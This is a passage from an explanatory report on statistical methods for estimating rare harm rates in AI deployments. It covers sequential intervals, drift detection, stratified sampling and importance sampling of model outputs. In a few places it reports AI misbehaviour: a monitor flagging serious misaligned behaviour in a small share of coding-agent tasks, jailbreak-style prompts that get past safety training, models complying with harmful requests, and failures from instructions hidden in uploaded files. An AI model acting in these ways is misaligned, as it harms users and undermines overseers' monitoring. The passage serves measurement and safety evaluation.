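An interval that allows unlimited looks at the data is about twice as wide as the exact one, and matching the exact interval's width would take more than four times as many conversations. Detection is also slower. In a simulated trial with 200 people per group, Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, found that a method of this kind had detected a small real effect 21% of the time, against 52% for a single test planned at that size. But in trials with no effect, it gave a false alarm 2.2% of the time after 100 looks, compared with 37.6% for an unadjusted test.

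A company can narrow the interval by choosing its weights well. The guarantee holds for any weighting that gives every rate some weight, but the Jeffreys prior puts most of its weight on rates that nobody expects for a rare harm. With a beta distribution whose parameters are 1 and 1,000, which has a mean of about 0.1%, the interval for 41 failures runs from 0.024% to 0.065%. That is 1.6 times as wide as the exact interval, compared with 2.1 times for the Jeffreys prior. The company has to choose the weights before it sees any data, because choosing them afterward to get the most favorable interval would bring back the original problem.

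*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) also includes a one-sided version of the beta-binomial method, which would suit a company that only needs an upper bound. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use methods based on betting. For each candidate rate, an imaginary gambler bets against it in a game that is fair if the rate is correct, and the method drops the rate once the gambler has 20 times the starting money. The bets adapt to how much the data actually vary, which in Asiaee's experiments reduced the number of tests needed to support a claim by a factor of 10 to 30 compared with the Hoeffding version.

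### Bayesian updating and the stopping rule

Bayesian updating handles new data with very little arithmetic. With the Jeffreys prior, the company just adds the new counts to the two parameters of the beta distribution. The result, called the posterior, is the same whether the data arrive in one batch or in three. After x failures in n conversations its mean is

(x + ½) / (n + 1)

| Data so far | Posterior mean | Probability that the rate is below 0.05% |
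|---|---|---|
| 0 in 1,000 | 0.050% | 68% |
| 3 in 10,000 | 0.035% | 81% |
| 41 in 100,000 | 0.041% | 90% |

The observed rate started at zero and rose. The posterior mean started above zero because the prior adds half a failure, which has a large effect when the sample contains none. The last column provides information that people often ask for and that a confidence interval can't give.

Many Bayesians also hold that the reason for stopping is irrelevant. The probability of the data depends on p through p⁴¹(1 − p)⁹⁹⁹⁵⁹, whether the company planned to grade 100,000 conversations or stopped when it liked the result, so the posterior is the same either way. Critics reply that a company can exploit this by stopping as soon as the posterior gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.05%. If the true rate is exactly 0.05%, a company that can keep grading indefinitely is certain to reach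 that point eventually.

Both sides are right, because they are talking about different guarantees. If true rates across many harms followed the prior, about 95% or more of the claims made at 95% posterior probability would be correct under any stopping rule. This guarantee is an average over the prior, so it may not hold for a particular true rate. The Jeffreys prior also describes the harms here poorly. It gives only about a 2% probability to rates below 0.1%, so the average is mostly over harms far more common than anyone believes these are.

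*Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) shows more exactly when stopping rules matter for Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data. A Bayes factor against a single rate, such as exactly 0.05%, has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if that rate is true. An ordinary Bayes factor against a range, such as "0.05% or more", has this guarantee only on average over the prior within the range, and a special construction is needed to extend it to every rate in the range. Patra and Jha likewise conclude that Bayesian methods are immune to stopping rules only under certain conditions, and they recommend simulating the error rates of any Bayesian design that allows early stopping.

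The beta-binomial confidence sequence is a collection of Bayes factors, one against each candidate rate. Pace and Salvan show that it keeps exactly those rates whose posterior density is at least a twentieth of their prior density. The ordinary Bayesian interval keeps the middle 95% of the posterior, which is why it is narrower with the same prior and data. A company could reasonably use the posterior for its own decisions. The confidence sequence is safer for a published figure, because readers may not share the prior and can't check why the company stopped sampling.

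### Testing whether new data conflict with an old figure

After publishing a rate of 3 failures in 10,000 conversations, the company grades another 90,000 and finds 38 more failures, for a total of 41 in 100,000. To check whether the new data conflict with the old figure, it should compare the first batch (3 in 10,000) with the second (38 in 90,000). The total includes the first batch, so comparing 0.03% with 0.041% partly compares the old data with themselves.

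The calculation takes the 41 failures as given and asks how they fell between the batches. Pace and Salvan use the same device of fixing the total when they compare two rates. If the rate was the same throughout, each failure had a 10% chance of landing in the first batch, because that batch holds 10% of the conversations. About four should have landed there on average. The chance of three or fewer is

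P(X ≤ 3) ≈ 0.40, where X is binomial with 41 trials and probability 0.1

A split at least this uneven in that direction is common, so the new data are no reason to think the rate changed or the first figure was wrong.

The test could find no conflict despite a large change in the failure rate, though, because the first batch contained so few failures. The chance of seeing so few would have fallen below 2.5% only if the second batch had contained at least 82 failures, a rate of 0.091%, which is three times the original estimate.

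Treating the overlapping totals as independent samples makes the test weaker still. The uncertainty in the difference between the old average and the new overall average is proportional to √(1/n − 1/N), where n is the old sample size and N is the new total sample size. The formula for independent samples has a plus sign instead. In this example, using it overstates the uncertainty by about 11%. If the second batch were the same size as the first, the overstatement would be 73%, and the company could miss a real conflict.

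### Why published zeros tend to rise

Some early figures rise even when the model hasn't changed, because companies with low figures were more likely to publish. Suppose 100 companies each grade 1,000 conversations for a harm with a true rate of 0.03%. The chance that a sample contains no failures is 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰, or 74%, so about 74 companies measure a rate of zero. If only those companies publish, every published figure is too low.

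Suppose each company now grades another 10,000 conversations. About 95% of the companies will find at least one failure, so roughly 70 of the 74 published rates will rise, and none can fall. The 26 companies that did not publish had found an average rate of about 0.12%, and most of their rates will fall. If all 100 had published, their first figures would have averaged 0.03%, and the later figures would show no general trend. The apparent increase arises entirely because companies chose which figures to publish.

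This kind of selection affects intervals too. Patra and Jha describe an analysis of 23,551 medical trials, which estimated that among trials with the p-values researchers most often report as significant, 95% intervals covered the true effect only about 90% of the time. For harm rates, the upper bound is safer to publish than the zero. The bound for a clean sample of 1,000 is 0.3%, well above the true rate of 0.03%. But if the true rate were 0.4%, about 2% of samples would be clean, and every bound published from one of them would be too low. The 95% guarantee applies to all the samples a company draws, and it no longer holds if the company publishes only the clean ones. The company can avoid this problem by committing, before grading starts, to publish the result whatever it is.

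### When the rate itself changes

All the methods so far assume that the rate stays the same while data accumulate, but it can drift. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists causes of drift including new models, changing users, changes in the documents that a model searches, and new kinds of attack. When the rate drifts, pooling old and new data gives an average that may describe neither period.

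Suppose the company has found 41 failures in 100,000 conversations when it releases a new model, and the harm rate doubles. The next 20,000 conversations contain 16 failures. The pooled rate is 57 in 120,000, or 0.048%, which looks like a small change from 0.041%. The rate in the new conversations alone is 0.08%. Under the batch test, if the harm rate had not changed, the second batch would contain 16 or more of the 57 failures only about 2% of the time. The company should report the new model's rate separately. If it also wants a rate for the whole quarter, it should weight each model's rate by its share of traffic, because the sample may heavily overrepresent the old model.

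Data from one model can be a poor guide to the model that replaces it. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested a method that gives a set of possible answers to a multiple-choice question and aims to leave out the right one at most 10% of the time. After a smaller language model replaced the original, the method left out the right answer 16.4% of the time when its threshold was set with the old model's data, and 9.9% of the time when it was set with fresh data from the new model.

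A company that knows when a change happened can start a new count on that date. If it doesn't know, one way to detect a doubling is to keep a running score that compares two hypothesized rates, 0.082% and 0.041%. Each failure adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the score, and each harmless conversation subtracts about 0.0004, so roughly 1,700 harmless conversations cancel one failure. The company raises an alarm when the score reaches ln 20, or about 3. By the same argument as for Robbins' method, if the rate is still 0.041%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. If the rate has doubled, the alarm takes about 20,000 conversations on average.

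When the date of a change is unknown, evaluators usually reset the score to zero whenever it would go negative, a method the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for factory inspection. Without the reset, months of good results could push the score so low that a later rise in the harm rate would take a long time to show. A false alarm will still happen eventually, so the company sets the threshold by how often it can tolerate one. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay, and Xie treats this trade-off as the central problem of monitoring.

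When harms are rare, the estimate of the old rate is itself uncertain. If the true rate had been 0.055%, near the top of the exact interval for 41 failures, the score based on 0.041% would have about a 50% chance of eventually raising a false alarm, instead of 5%. A company can guard against this by using the upper end of the old interval as its baseline, which slows detection, or by using the batch comparison, which allows for uncertainty in both the old and new rates. If the rate normally varies a little from week to week, the baseline has to allow for that as well.

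An alarm shows that the data no longer fit the old rate, but not why. Xie recommends responses such as an audit or human review, and notes that a change may require suspending the old statistical guarantees and rebuilding them. For a harm rate, rebuilding means starting a new confidence sequence with data from after the change.

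## Choosing which conversations to sample

The calculations so far assume that a company samples conversations uniformly, giving each one the same chance of selection. A uniform sample represents ordinary use without adjustment, but it contains very few failures when the harm is rare. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, found that the company's GPT-5.4 model produced disallowed depictions of violence in 13.7 of every 100,000 turns. At that rate, a uniform sample of 10,000 turns would contain one or two cases. Estimating the rate to within ±20% requires 96 cases, or about 700,000 turns.

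The company can find failures much faster by searching where they are likely. It can collect difficult prompts into a challenge set, or oversample risky conversations from real traffic and correct for the oversampling afterward. Only the second approach lets it estimate how often the harm happens in real use.

### Why a larger challenge set doesn't help

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results on conversations that OpenAI picked because its existing models handled them badly. OpenAI cautions that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." It also runs these tests without the extra safeguards used in deployment.

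Adding more prompts can't fix this. Suppose 1 in 10,000 real conversations is of a difficult kind on which the model fails 20% of the time, and it fails in 0.001% of the rest. The rate in real use is

0.0001 × 20% + 0.9999 × 0.001% ≈ 0.003%

A model fails on 20% of the prompts in a challenge set of difficult conversations. Increasing the set from 1,000 prompts to 100,000 reduces the margin of error from 2.5 percentage points to 0.25, but the estimate stays near 20%. Calculating the failure rate across all conversations, 0.003%, also requires knowing how common the difficult ones are and how often the model fails in the rest, and a challenge set of any size provides neither number.

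There is no fixed conversion factor either. Williams and colleagues give both kinds of rate for GPT-5.4, and the ratio between them varies enormously.

| Category | Failure rate on challenge set | Failures per 100,000 turns in real use | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |

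Sexual content was the most common of these failures in real use, although its challenge-set rate was less than half the rate for violence. The challenge-set rate was zero for helping with illegal acts that don't involve direct violence, but real users were still getting such help.

Challenge sets are better suited to comparing models, but the choice of prompts still affects the comparison. In one of its tests of Astra, OpenAI used prompts designed to get past the safety training of earlier models, and it notes that those models were therefore expected to score lower. If two models each fail on 5% of prompts, but on different ones, a set made up of the first model's failures would make it look far less safe than the second, although the two are equally safe overall.

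### Weighting an uneven sample

In stratified sampling, the company divides its traffic into groups, called strata, and samples each one separately. For example, if it had 10 million conversations last month and a classifier (a model that scores each conversation for risk) marked 1% of them as high risk, the strata would be 100,000 high-risk conversations and 9.9 million others.

The company draws 5,000 conversations at random from each group, so a high-risk conversation has a 1 in 20 chance of being selected and a low-risk one has a 1 in 1,980 chance. The graders find 150 failures in the high-risk sample and one in the low-risk sample.

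Simply pooling the samples would give 151 failures in 10,000 conversations, or 1.51%, which is far too high because half the sample came from the riskiest 1% of traffic. Instead, the company counts each failure as many times as the number of conversations it stands for:

150 × 20 + 1 × 1,980 = 4,980

Dividing by 10 million gives a rate of 0.0498%, or about 0.050%.

This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If yᵢ is 1 when sampled conversation i is a failure and 0 otherwise, πᵢ is its chance of selection and N is the total number of conversations, then

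estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

where the sum runs over the sample. A conversation with a 1 in 1,980 chance of selection turns up in one sample out of 1,980 on average, and counts 1,980 times when it does. Across many repeated samples, it therefore counts exactly once on average. The same is true of every other conversation, so the estimate has no systematic tendency to be too high or too low, provided the grading is correct.

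This works even with a poor classifier. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that its errors make the estimate less precise but can't bias it, because a person still labels every sampled item.

The company needs to know every selection probability, and none can be zero. Chatterji and colleagues drew their ChatGPT messages from a table that was itself a sample, taken at a rate that changed over time, and they adjusted their weights to account for this. The Claude feedback that Sharma and colleagues studied can't be corrected this way, because nobody knows how likely each user was to send it.

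### How far one failure moves the estimate

In the example, the 150 high-risk failures contribute 0.030 percentage points to the estimate, and the single low-risk failure contributes 0.020, or 40% of the total.

| Failures in the low-risk sample | Estimated overall rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030% |
| 1 | 0.050% |
| 2 | 0.070% |

One more or one fewer high-risk failure would change the estimate by 0.0002 percentage points. If the true low-risk rate is 1 in 5,000, the low-risk sample has a 37% chance of containing no failures, a 37% chance of containing one and a 26% chance of containing more. Chance therefore largely determines whether the company publishes 0.030%, 0.050% or something higher. If the sample contains one low-risk failure and the grader decides it wasn't a failure after all, the published rate falls by 40%, from 0.050% to 0.030%.

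The variance of the estimate shows the same imbalance. If Wₕ is a group's share of traffic, pₕ its failure rate and nₕ its sample size, then for samples that are small compared with their groups

variance ≈ Σ Wₕ² pₕ(1 − pₕ)/nₕ

The low-risk group accounts for more than 98% of the variance in this example. The rule for uniform samples, that the margin depends on the number of failures, does not apply. A uniform sample with 151 failures would have a margin of ±16%, but the margin here is nearly ±80%.

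Even that figure comes from a bell-curve approximation, which is unreliable with only one failure. The exact interval for 1 failure in 5,000 is 0.0005% to 0.11%. Adding the high-risk contribution, and ignoring its small uncertainty, gives an overall range of about 0.03% to 0.14%.

If the company found no failures in its sample of low-risk conversations, the formula would give that group a variance of zero. The 95% interval would shrink to between 0.025% and 0.035%, as if low-risk conversations were known never to fail. But by the rule of three, their failure rate could be as high as 0.06%, which would put the overall rate at about 0.09%. The company should publish that upper bound alongside its estimate of 0.030%.

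### Dividing the labels between groups

A uniform sample of 10,000 conversations would have contained about 5 failures, compared with 151 in the stratified sample, but its standard error would have been only slightly larger, at 0.022 percentage points instead of 0.020. The stratified sample is about as precise as a uniform sample of 12,500 conversations.

The gain is small because the classifier put only 60% of the failures in the high-risk group. If it had put 95% of them there, with the same overall rate, the 10,000 labels would have given as precise an estimate as about 85,000 from a uniform sample. When harms are very rare, the benefit depends mostly on how few failures the classifier misses.

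A different split of the labels would also help. The best one, known as Neyman allocation, samples each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results, as Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, explain. For a yes-or-no label, that means

nₕ ∝ Nₕ √(pₕ(1 − pₕ))

where Nₕ is the number of conversations in the group. In the example, this puts 89% of the labels in the low-risk group. The company would expect to find about 34 failures instead of 151, but its estimate would be as precise as one from a uniform sample of 20,000. Finding as many failures as possible and estimating their rate as precisely as possible are different goals, and they call for different samples.

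To use the formula, however, the company needs the failure rates it is trying to measure. It could estimate them from a small pilot sample, but a sample of 100 low-risk conversations would contain no failures 98% of the time. With a rate of zero, the formula would then assign no further labels to the low-risk group, which contains 40% of the failures.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) avoids this by adding half a correct and half an incorrect answer to each group's pilot results. With its pilots of ten, a group with no failures in its pilot gets an assumed failure rate of 4.5%. For a rare harm, both pilots would usually contain no failures, so the remaining labels would go to the groups roughly in proportion to their size. This avoids the worst mistake but loses most of the benefit of having a classifier.

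Morikawa and colleagues instead choose one item at a time, using random draws from the plausible values of each group's variance, so that a group with little data still gets sampled. When they replayed real online comments, this method reduced the mean squared error by about 7% to 14% compared with an equal split. Methods that relied on sparse pilot results could do more than ten times worse than the ideal allocation. An equal split therefore seems a sensible default when a company knows little about the rates.

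Wei and colleagues found larger savings for more common violations. In a simulation with 1.7 million comments, the best version of stratified sampling saved up to half of the labels that uniform sampling needed, while the worst versions saved almost none. For six Reddit forums, they calculated savings of 15% to 42%. Violation rates in those forums were between 1.5% and 7%, so those savings may not apply to a harm that occurs once in 2,000 conversations.

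A uniform sample may contain no examples of still rarer harms. Williams and colleagues describe a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A uniform sample of a million conversations would miss it about 90% of the time. They suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to contain failures, then correcting for the bias. Importance sampling applies the same correction when researchers skew a model's outputs.

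### Daily measurements at Pinterest

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily for more than a year at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. The system estimates the share of views that went to content violating a given policy, so items with more views count for more.

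Each day the system draws a sample of the items that people viewed. An item's chance of selection in each draw is proportional to

viewsᵛ × (risk scoreᵍ + ε)

The risk score comes from Pinterest's content safety models. The exponents v and g control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and ε is a small constant. With both exponents set to 1, an item with a risk score of 0.8 is about 80 times as likely to be drawn as one with the same views and a score of 0.01.

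An AI model then labels each sampled item according to a written policy, and Pinterest regularly checks its labels against people's judgments. To estimate the rate, the system divides each item's views by its selection probability, then divides the sum of these results for violating items by the sum for all sampled items. This is a version of inverse-probability weighting for samples in which the same item can be drawn twice. The 95% interval comes from how much the weighted results vary within the sample.

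Using risk scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6.0 to 11.4, depending on the policy, compared with sampling by views alone. As in the worked example, finding more violations doesn't make the estimate more precise by the same factor. Dobi and colleagues therefore also monitor the effective sample size, which falls when a few items carry very large weights.

The system labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each of three policies. This gives it an 80% chance of detecting a week-to-week change of 5.0% to 6.5% in the rate. By the team's formula, this corresponds to daily margins of about ±7% to ±9%. The formula assumes that errors on different days are independent, so Dobi and colleagues treat it as a best case. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential, so outsiders can't tell how rare the violations are.

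The weights create the same weakness as the single low-risk failure. If both exponents are 1, the views cancel out and a violating item has a weight roughly proportional to 1 divided by its risk score. A violation that the safety models scored as harmless can therefore move the day's figure. Pinterest keeps the sampled items so that staff can check whether such a jump reflects a real change. The team found that in many policy areas, daily fluctuations came more from difficult labeling decisions and changes in the topics people viewed than from sampling error, so extra labels alone would not remove them.

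When Pinterest updates the risk model, it computes the rate with both the old and new scores. The two estimates should agree within sampling error, although their intervals may differ in width. An AI company that stratifies its traffic could do the same before publishing a rate based on a new classifier.

Facebook and Instagram also oversample risky areas for some kinds of violation. Meta's *Prevalence* gives the example of sampling views in Groups more heavily than views in Feed if violations are more common in Groups. For very rare violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit, which it says may move by a few hundredths of a percentage point between reports without any real change in prevalence. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the next reports will reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence, so a jump in those reports could come from the new method.

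### Traffic left out of the sample

Weighting can't correct for conversations that had no chance of selection. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations from OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also excluded Temporary Chats, OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and the API, through which other companies build on OpenAI's models. Because of technical limits, they dropped conversations with file attachments too. They say their rates best represent the remaining "filtered slice" of traffic.

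If a share e of traffic is missing, the rate for all traffic is

(1 − e) × rate in included traffic + e × rate in excluded traffic

Suppose 30% of conversations are missing from the pool being sampled, and the failure rate in the rest is 0.05%. The overall rate is 0.035% if the missing conversations contain no failures, and 0.08% if they fail three times as often as the rest. A larger sample makes only the estimate for the conversations in the pool more precise.

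Leaving out some conversations can make an estimated harm rate too high or too low, depending on the harm. Chatterji and colleagues left out banned accounts, and a misuse rate calculated that way would probably be too low. Leaving out business customers could make the rate of emotional reliance look higher than it is across all traffic, because people at work are less likely to treat a chatbot as a companion. A sample without attachments can't show failures caused by instructions hidden in uploaded files.

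Real tasks can also come from an unusual group of users. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had it redo the last step of 54,218 Codex tasks from its own staff. A monitoring system flagged serious misaligned behavior in 0.063% of them, compared with 0.135% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the results do not directly measure safety for outside customers, who use the tool differently. Some outside testers can't see company logs, so they use public chat collections, which have the same limitation.

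Exclusions can also change a published rate over time. If more users opt out, or the company starts including attachments, the next figure will describe a different population even if the model and its users behave as before. When the company adds a new kind of traffic, it can publish that period's rate with and without that traffic, so readers can see how much of the change comes from the wider sample. It can also count most excluded conversations without reading them, so it can at least tell readers what share of traffic the rate leaves out.

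## Experiments on estimating harms too rare to count

A sample of real traffic can contain only failures the model has already produced for users. To study rarer failures, a developer can run the model many times on the same prompt. Language models pick each word partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times may comply on the next try.

Repeated runs measure the probability of harm on one prompt, which is different from the harm rate. If Q(c) is that probability for prompt c, and s(c) is the share of all messages that consist of prompt c, then

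harm rate per message = Σ s(c) × Q(c)

where the sum runs over every prompt that people send. Most of the experiments below estimate Q(c) for prompts that the researchers chose, and leave s(c) out.

### Importance sampling of a model's answers

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next word, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when it generated 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

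Writing and grading 10,000 answers per request is expensive. Importance sampling needs fewer, because it draws the answers from an altered model that fails more often and then corrects for the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model writes answer x, let q(x) be the probability that the altered model writes it, and let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. With k answers from the altered model,

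estimated Q(c) = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

A model computes a probability for every word it writes, so the developer knows p and q exactly. The correction weights answers the way a developer would weight conversations from an uneven traffic sample.

Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 tries and the altered one does so 20% of the time. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 100 are harmful, with an average weight of 0.0005. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 0.01%, which matches the original model's true rate. A plain sample of 500 answers from the original model would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time.

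Angell and colleagues made each model less likely to refuse and could blend the altered model with the original. A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers, but the original would hardly ever write a growing share of them, so the weights become erratic. The team used a tenth of the requests to choose a good setting. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers usually have only for open models.

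For most requests, 1,000 weighted answers gave about the same estimate as a plain count of 10,000. The team reports that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, which the team tested with 20 leading questions each. It helped most where the behavior was rarest.

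The evidence is weaker at 1 in 10,000 than at 1 in 1,000 because the plain counts used as the reference are so uncertain. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 answers contains one failure on average, and the exact 95% interval for one observed failure runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The team also excluded requests with a count of zero. At this rate, 37% of counts would be zero and the rest would average 1.6 failures, so the remaining reference rates would be about 60% too high on average.

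### When the sampler misses a kind of failure

Importance sampling estimates the harm rate correctly on average if the altered model can write every harmful answer that the original can. A single estimate can still be far off, for example when a harm takes two forms and the alteration makes only one of them much more common.

| Form of the harm | Probability in the original model | Probability in the altered model |
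|---|---|---|
| A | 0.002% | 20% |
| B | 0.008% | 0.01% |

The true probability of harm is 0.01%. In 1,000 answers from the altered model, about 200 show form A and contribute a total of 0.002% to the estimate. Form B is absent from about 90% of samples this size, which leaves the estimate at 0.002%, five times too low. The 95% interval would still be only about ±12% of that estimate, because it is based on 200 failures. If form B appears once, that answer has a weight of 0.8 and raises the estimate to 0.082%, eight times too high.

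Extra data can therefore multiply an estimate that seemed stable. If the first form B answer is the 5,000th answer in the sample, the estimate rises from 0.002% to 0.018%, even though the model hasn't changed.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found errors of both kinds in practice. They trained versions of one model, Qwen3-8B, to write more secure code, then estimated how often those versions still produced insecure code in tasks involving short expressions and whole functions. For 41 combinations of task and model version, they obtained reference rates by directly counting failures, with at least five in each count. Some of these rates were as low as a few in 100,000.

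Their method, ALE, uses a series of altered models in which the failure becomes steadily more common, like settings on a dial. It first looks for a setting just below the point where the failure rate levels off. This step needs no graded answers, because it relies on how far the model's word probabilities have shifted. ALE then draws 1,024 answers at that setting and grades them. The failures show both the failure rate there, P, and the slope s at which the logarithm of the rate changes along the dial. If the slope stays constant over the distance d back to the target model, then

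estimated rate = P × e^(−sd)

In the team's main example, 124 of 1,024 answers failed at a setting 5.5 steps away from the fine-tuned model. With a slope of 1.5, chosen here for illustration, the estimate would be 12.1% × e^(−8.25), or about 0.003%. A slope of 1.65 would give 0.0014%, so overestimating the slope by 10% would more than halve the estimate.

Despite this sensitivity, 37 of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the reference. An older method, which fits a line through graded samples from four settings, had a median error of a factor of 2.11 on the same targets with the same number of graded answers, compared with 1.35 for ALE.

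The answers that ALE collects can also be used in the importance sampling formula, which allows a direct comparison. The table gives five of the twelve results for whole functions. The second column shows the share of reference failures whose programs also appeared among the altered model's failures.

| Reference rate (failures counted) | Failures also found in altered sample | ALE estimate ÷ reference | Importance sampling estimate ÷ reference |
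|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% (21) | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0.010% (5) | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.008% (8) | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 0.39% (20) | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 0.019% (29) | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

In the first row, importance sampling gave an estimate 77 times too low, and its 95% interval for the ratio ran only from 0.008 to 0.02. In the second, a single occurrence of one rare failure made the estimate 11 times too high. The grader was also unreliable in the second and third rows, where the code behind every reference failure had failed a security test without showing the flaw. Importance sampling was more accurate when the altered model reproduced nearly all the failures, but a developer can check whether it does only by running the large plain count that the method is supposed to replace.

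In another test, Reichherzer and colleagues raised the setting further and applied importance sampling to 35 targets. The median error was a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was too low by a factor of 283. At a slightly lower setting, a single answer had accounted for 99.1% of the estimate for the same target, and that answer was missing from the new sample.

### Sampling without an altered model

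*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model. It generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals. At each pause, it groups the unfinished answers by signs of where they are heading, then copies answers in sparse groups and drops some in crowded ones. Every answer has a weight, and the copying and dropping don't change a group's total weight. If a group with 2% of the weight ends up with 100 answers, each gets 0.02%. The estimated harm rate is the combined weight of the harmful answers. Poor grouping makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

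The team measured how often a tiny story-writing model continued a given opening with toxic text. About 1.05 million plain samples gave a reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000. The team then ran each method 40 times, with 14,336 samples per run. The average estimate from the best version of weighted ensemble sampling was within 1% of the reference, while the average from Angell and colleagues' method was 35% too high.

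That comparison is not decisive, because the reference rests on only 13 failures and its exact 95% interval, 0.66 to 2.1 in 100,000, includes both averages. Single runs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.07 in 100,000 for the version that came within 1% of the reference. By the team's measure, that version was about twice as efficient as plain counting. By the same formula, Angell and colleagues' method would be only about 0.6 times as efficient as plain counting on this prompt.

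Liu and colleagues also tested weighted ensemble sampling on Llama-3.1-8B with harmful requests, using 1,024 samples per run, five runs and a reference count of 10,000. For three requests with rates of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%, its average estimates were off by 14%, 16% and 26%, while those from Angell and colleagues' method were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. But the first two rates aren't low enough to need a special method. At 2.6%, the typical error is 0.50 percentage points for a plain sample of 1,024 and was 0.52 for weighted ensemble sampling. Weighted ensemble sampling was clearly better only at 0.25%, where its typical error was 0.07 points, against 0.16 for a plain sample.

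Weighted ensemble sampling has another advantage when a company widens its definition of harm. In one of the story tests, a lower toxicity threshold raised the reference rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. When Liu and colleagues regraded their existing samples, the weighted ensemble estimates were off by 1% to 14%. The importance sampling estimate was 58% too low because its altered model mostly produced the original kind of failure. A company that expects to restate old rates may care more about this difference than about a small gain in precision.

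### Guaranteed lower bounds

All the methods so far give estimates that can be too high or too low. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer that is certain to hold if the grader is right. The possible answers to a prompt form a tree that branches at every word, and the model gives the probability of each branch. Their program searches for branches that lead to harmful answers and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. Unexplored branches can only add to the total, so more computing can raise the bound but never lower it.

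The team reports results for four prompts on Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 3B, with a budget of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per bound. The lower bounds ranged from 0 to about 1 in 750,000. Plain sampling with the same budget yielded only about 11 to 95 complete answers and no failures, which gave exact upper limits between 4% and 28%. The true probabilities lie somewhere in these wide gaps, and the team had no reference counts to narrow them. A bound like this can refute a claim that a model never gives a certain answer, but it can't show how often the model does. The grader was also crude. In three of the four experiments, it only checked for forbidden words.

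Such bounds extend to a group of prompts. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) proves that the share of tested inputs whose lower bounds pass a threshold is at most the share whose true probabilities pass it. This covers only the tested inputs, so a claim about all users would still need a representative sample of prompts.

### Searching for the prompts that cause errors

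Importance sampling can also sample some prompts more often than others while leaving the model unchanged. Kim, Gu and colleagues did this with school mathematics problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), where "five nines" means 99.999% reliability. They wrote nine templates and varied the names and numbers to get about 100,000 versions of each. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and counted a failure when the majority of several answers to the same version was wrong.

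The errors clustered on particular inputs. In one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The method identifies which values tend to produce failures, samples them more often, and reweights the results to represent an even mix of versions. Typical standard errors were around 1% of the estimated failure rate. On one template, both models were more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen's failure rate of 0.0614% was 2.4 times gpt-oss-20b's rate of 0.0254%.

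The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini on one template with a majority vote of 16 answers. With a vote of four answers, the saving on the same template was only 6%. Most savings were by a factor of between 1 and 17, and they were smallest where failures were common or scattered.

To get a reference value, Kim and colleagues made a billion random draws from stored answers, with 16 to 40 answers stored for each version of a problem. They reported only settings where the 99% intervals contained the reference value in 98% to 100% of repeated runs.

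Where they saw no failures in a million draws, they gave an upper bound of 0.00053%. The rule of three would give 0.0003%. Their bound is higher because it is the top of a two-sided 99% exact interval:

1 − 0.005^(1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.00053%

The million draws came from the stored answers, so the bound does not account for chance variation in the answers the models originally gave.

### From one prompt to all users

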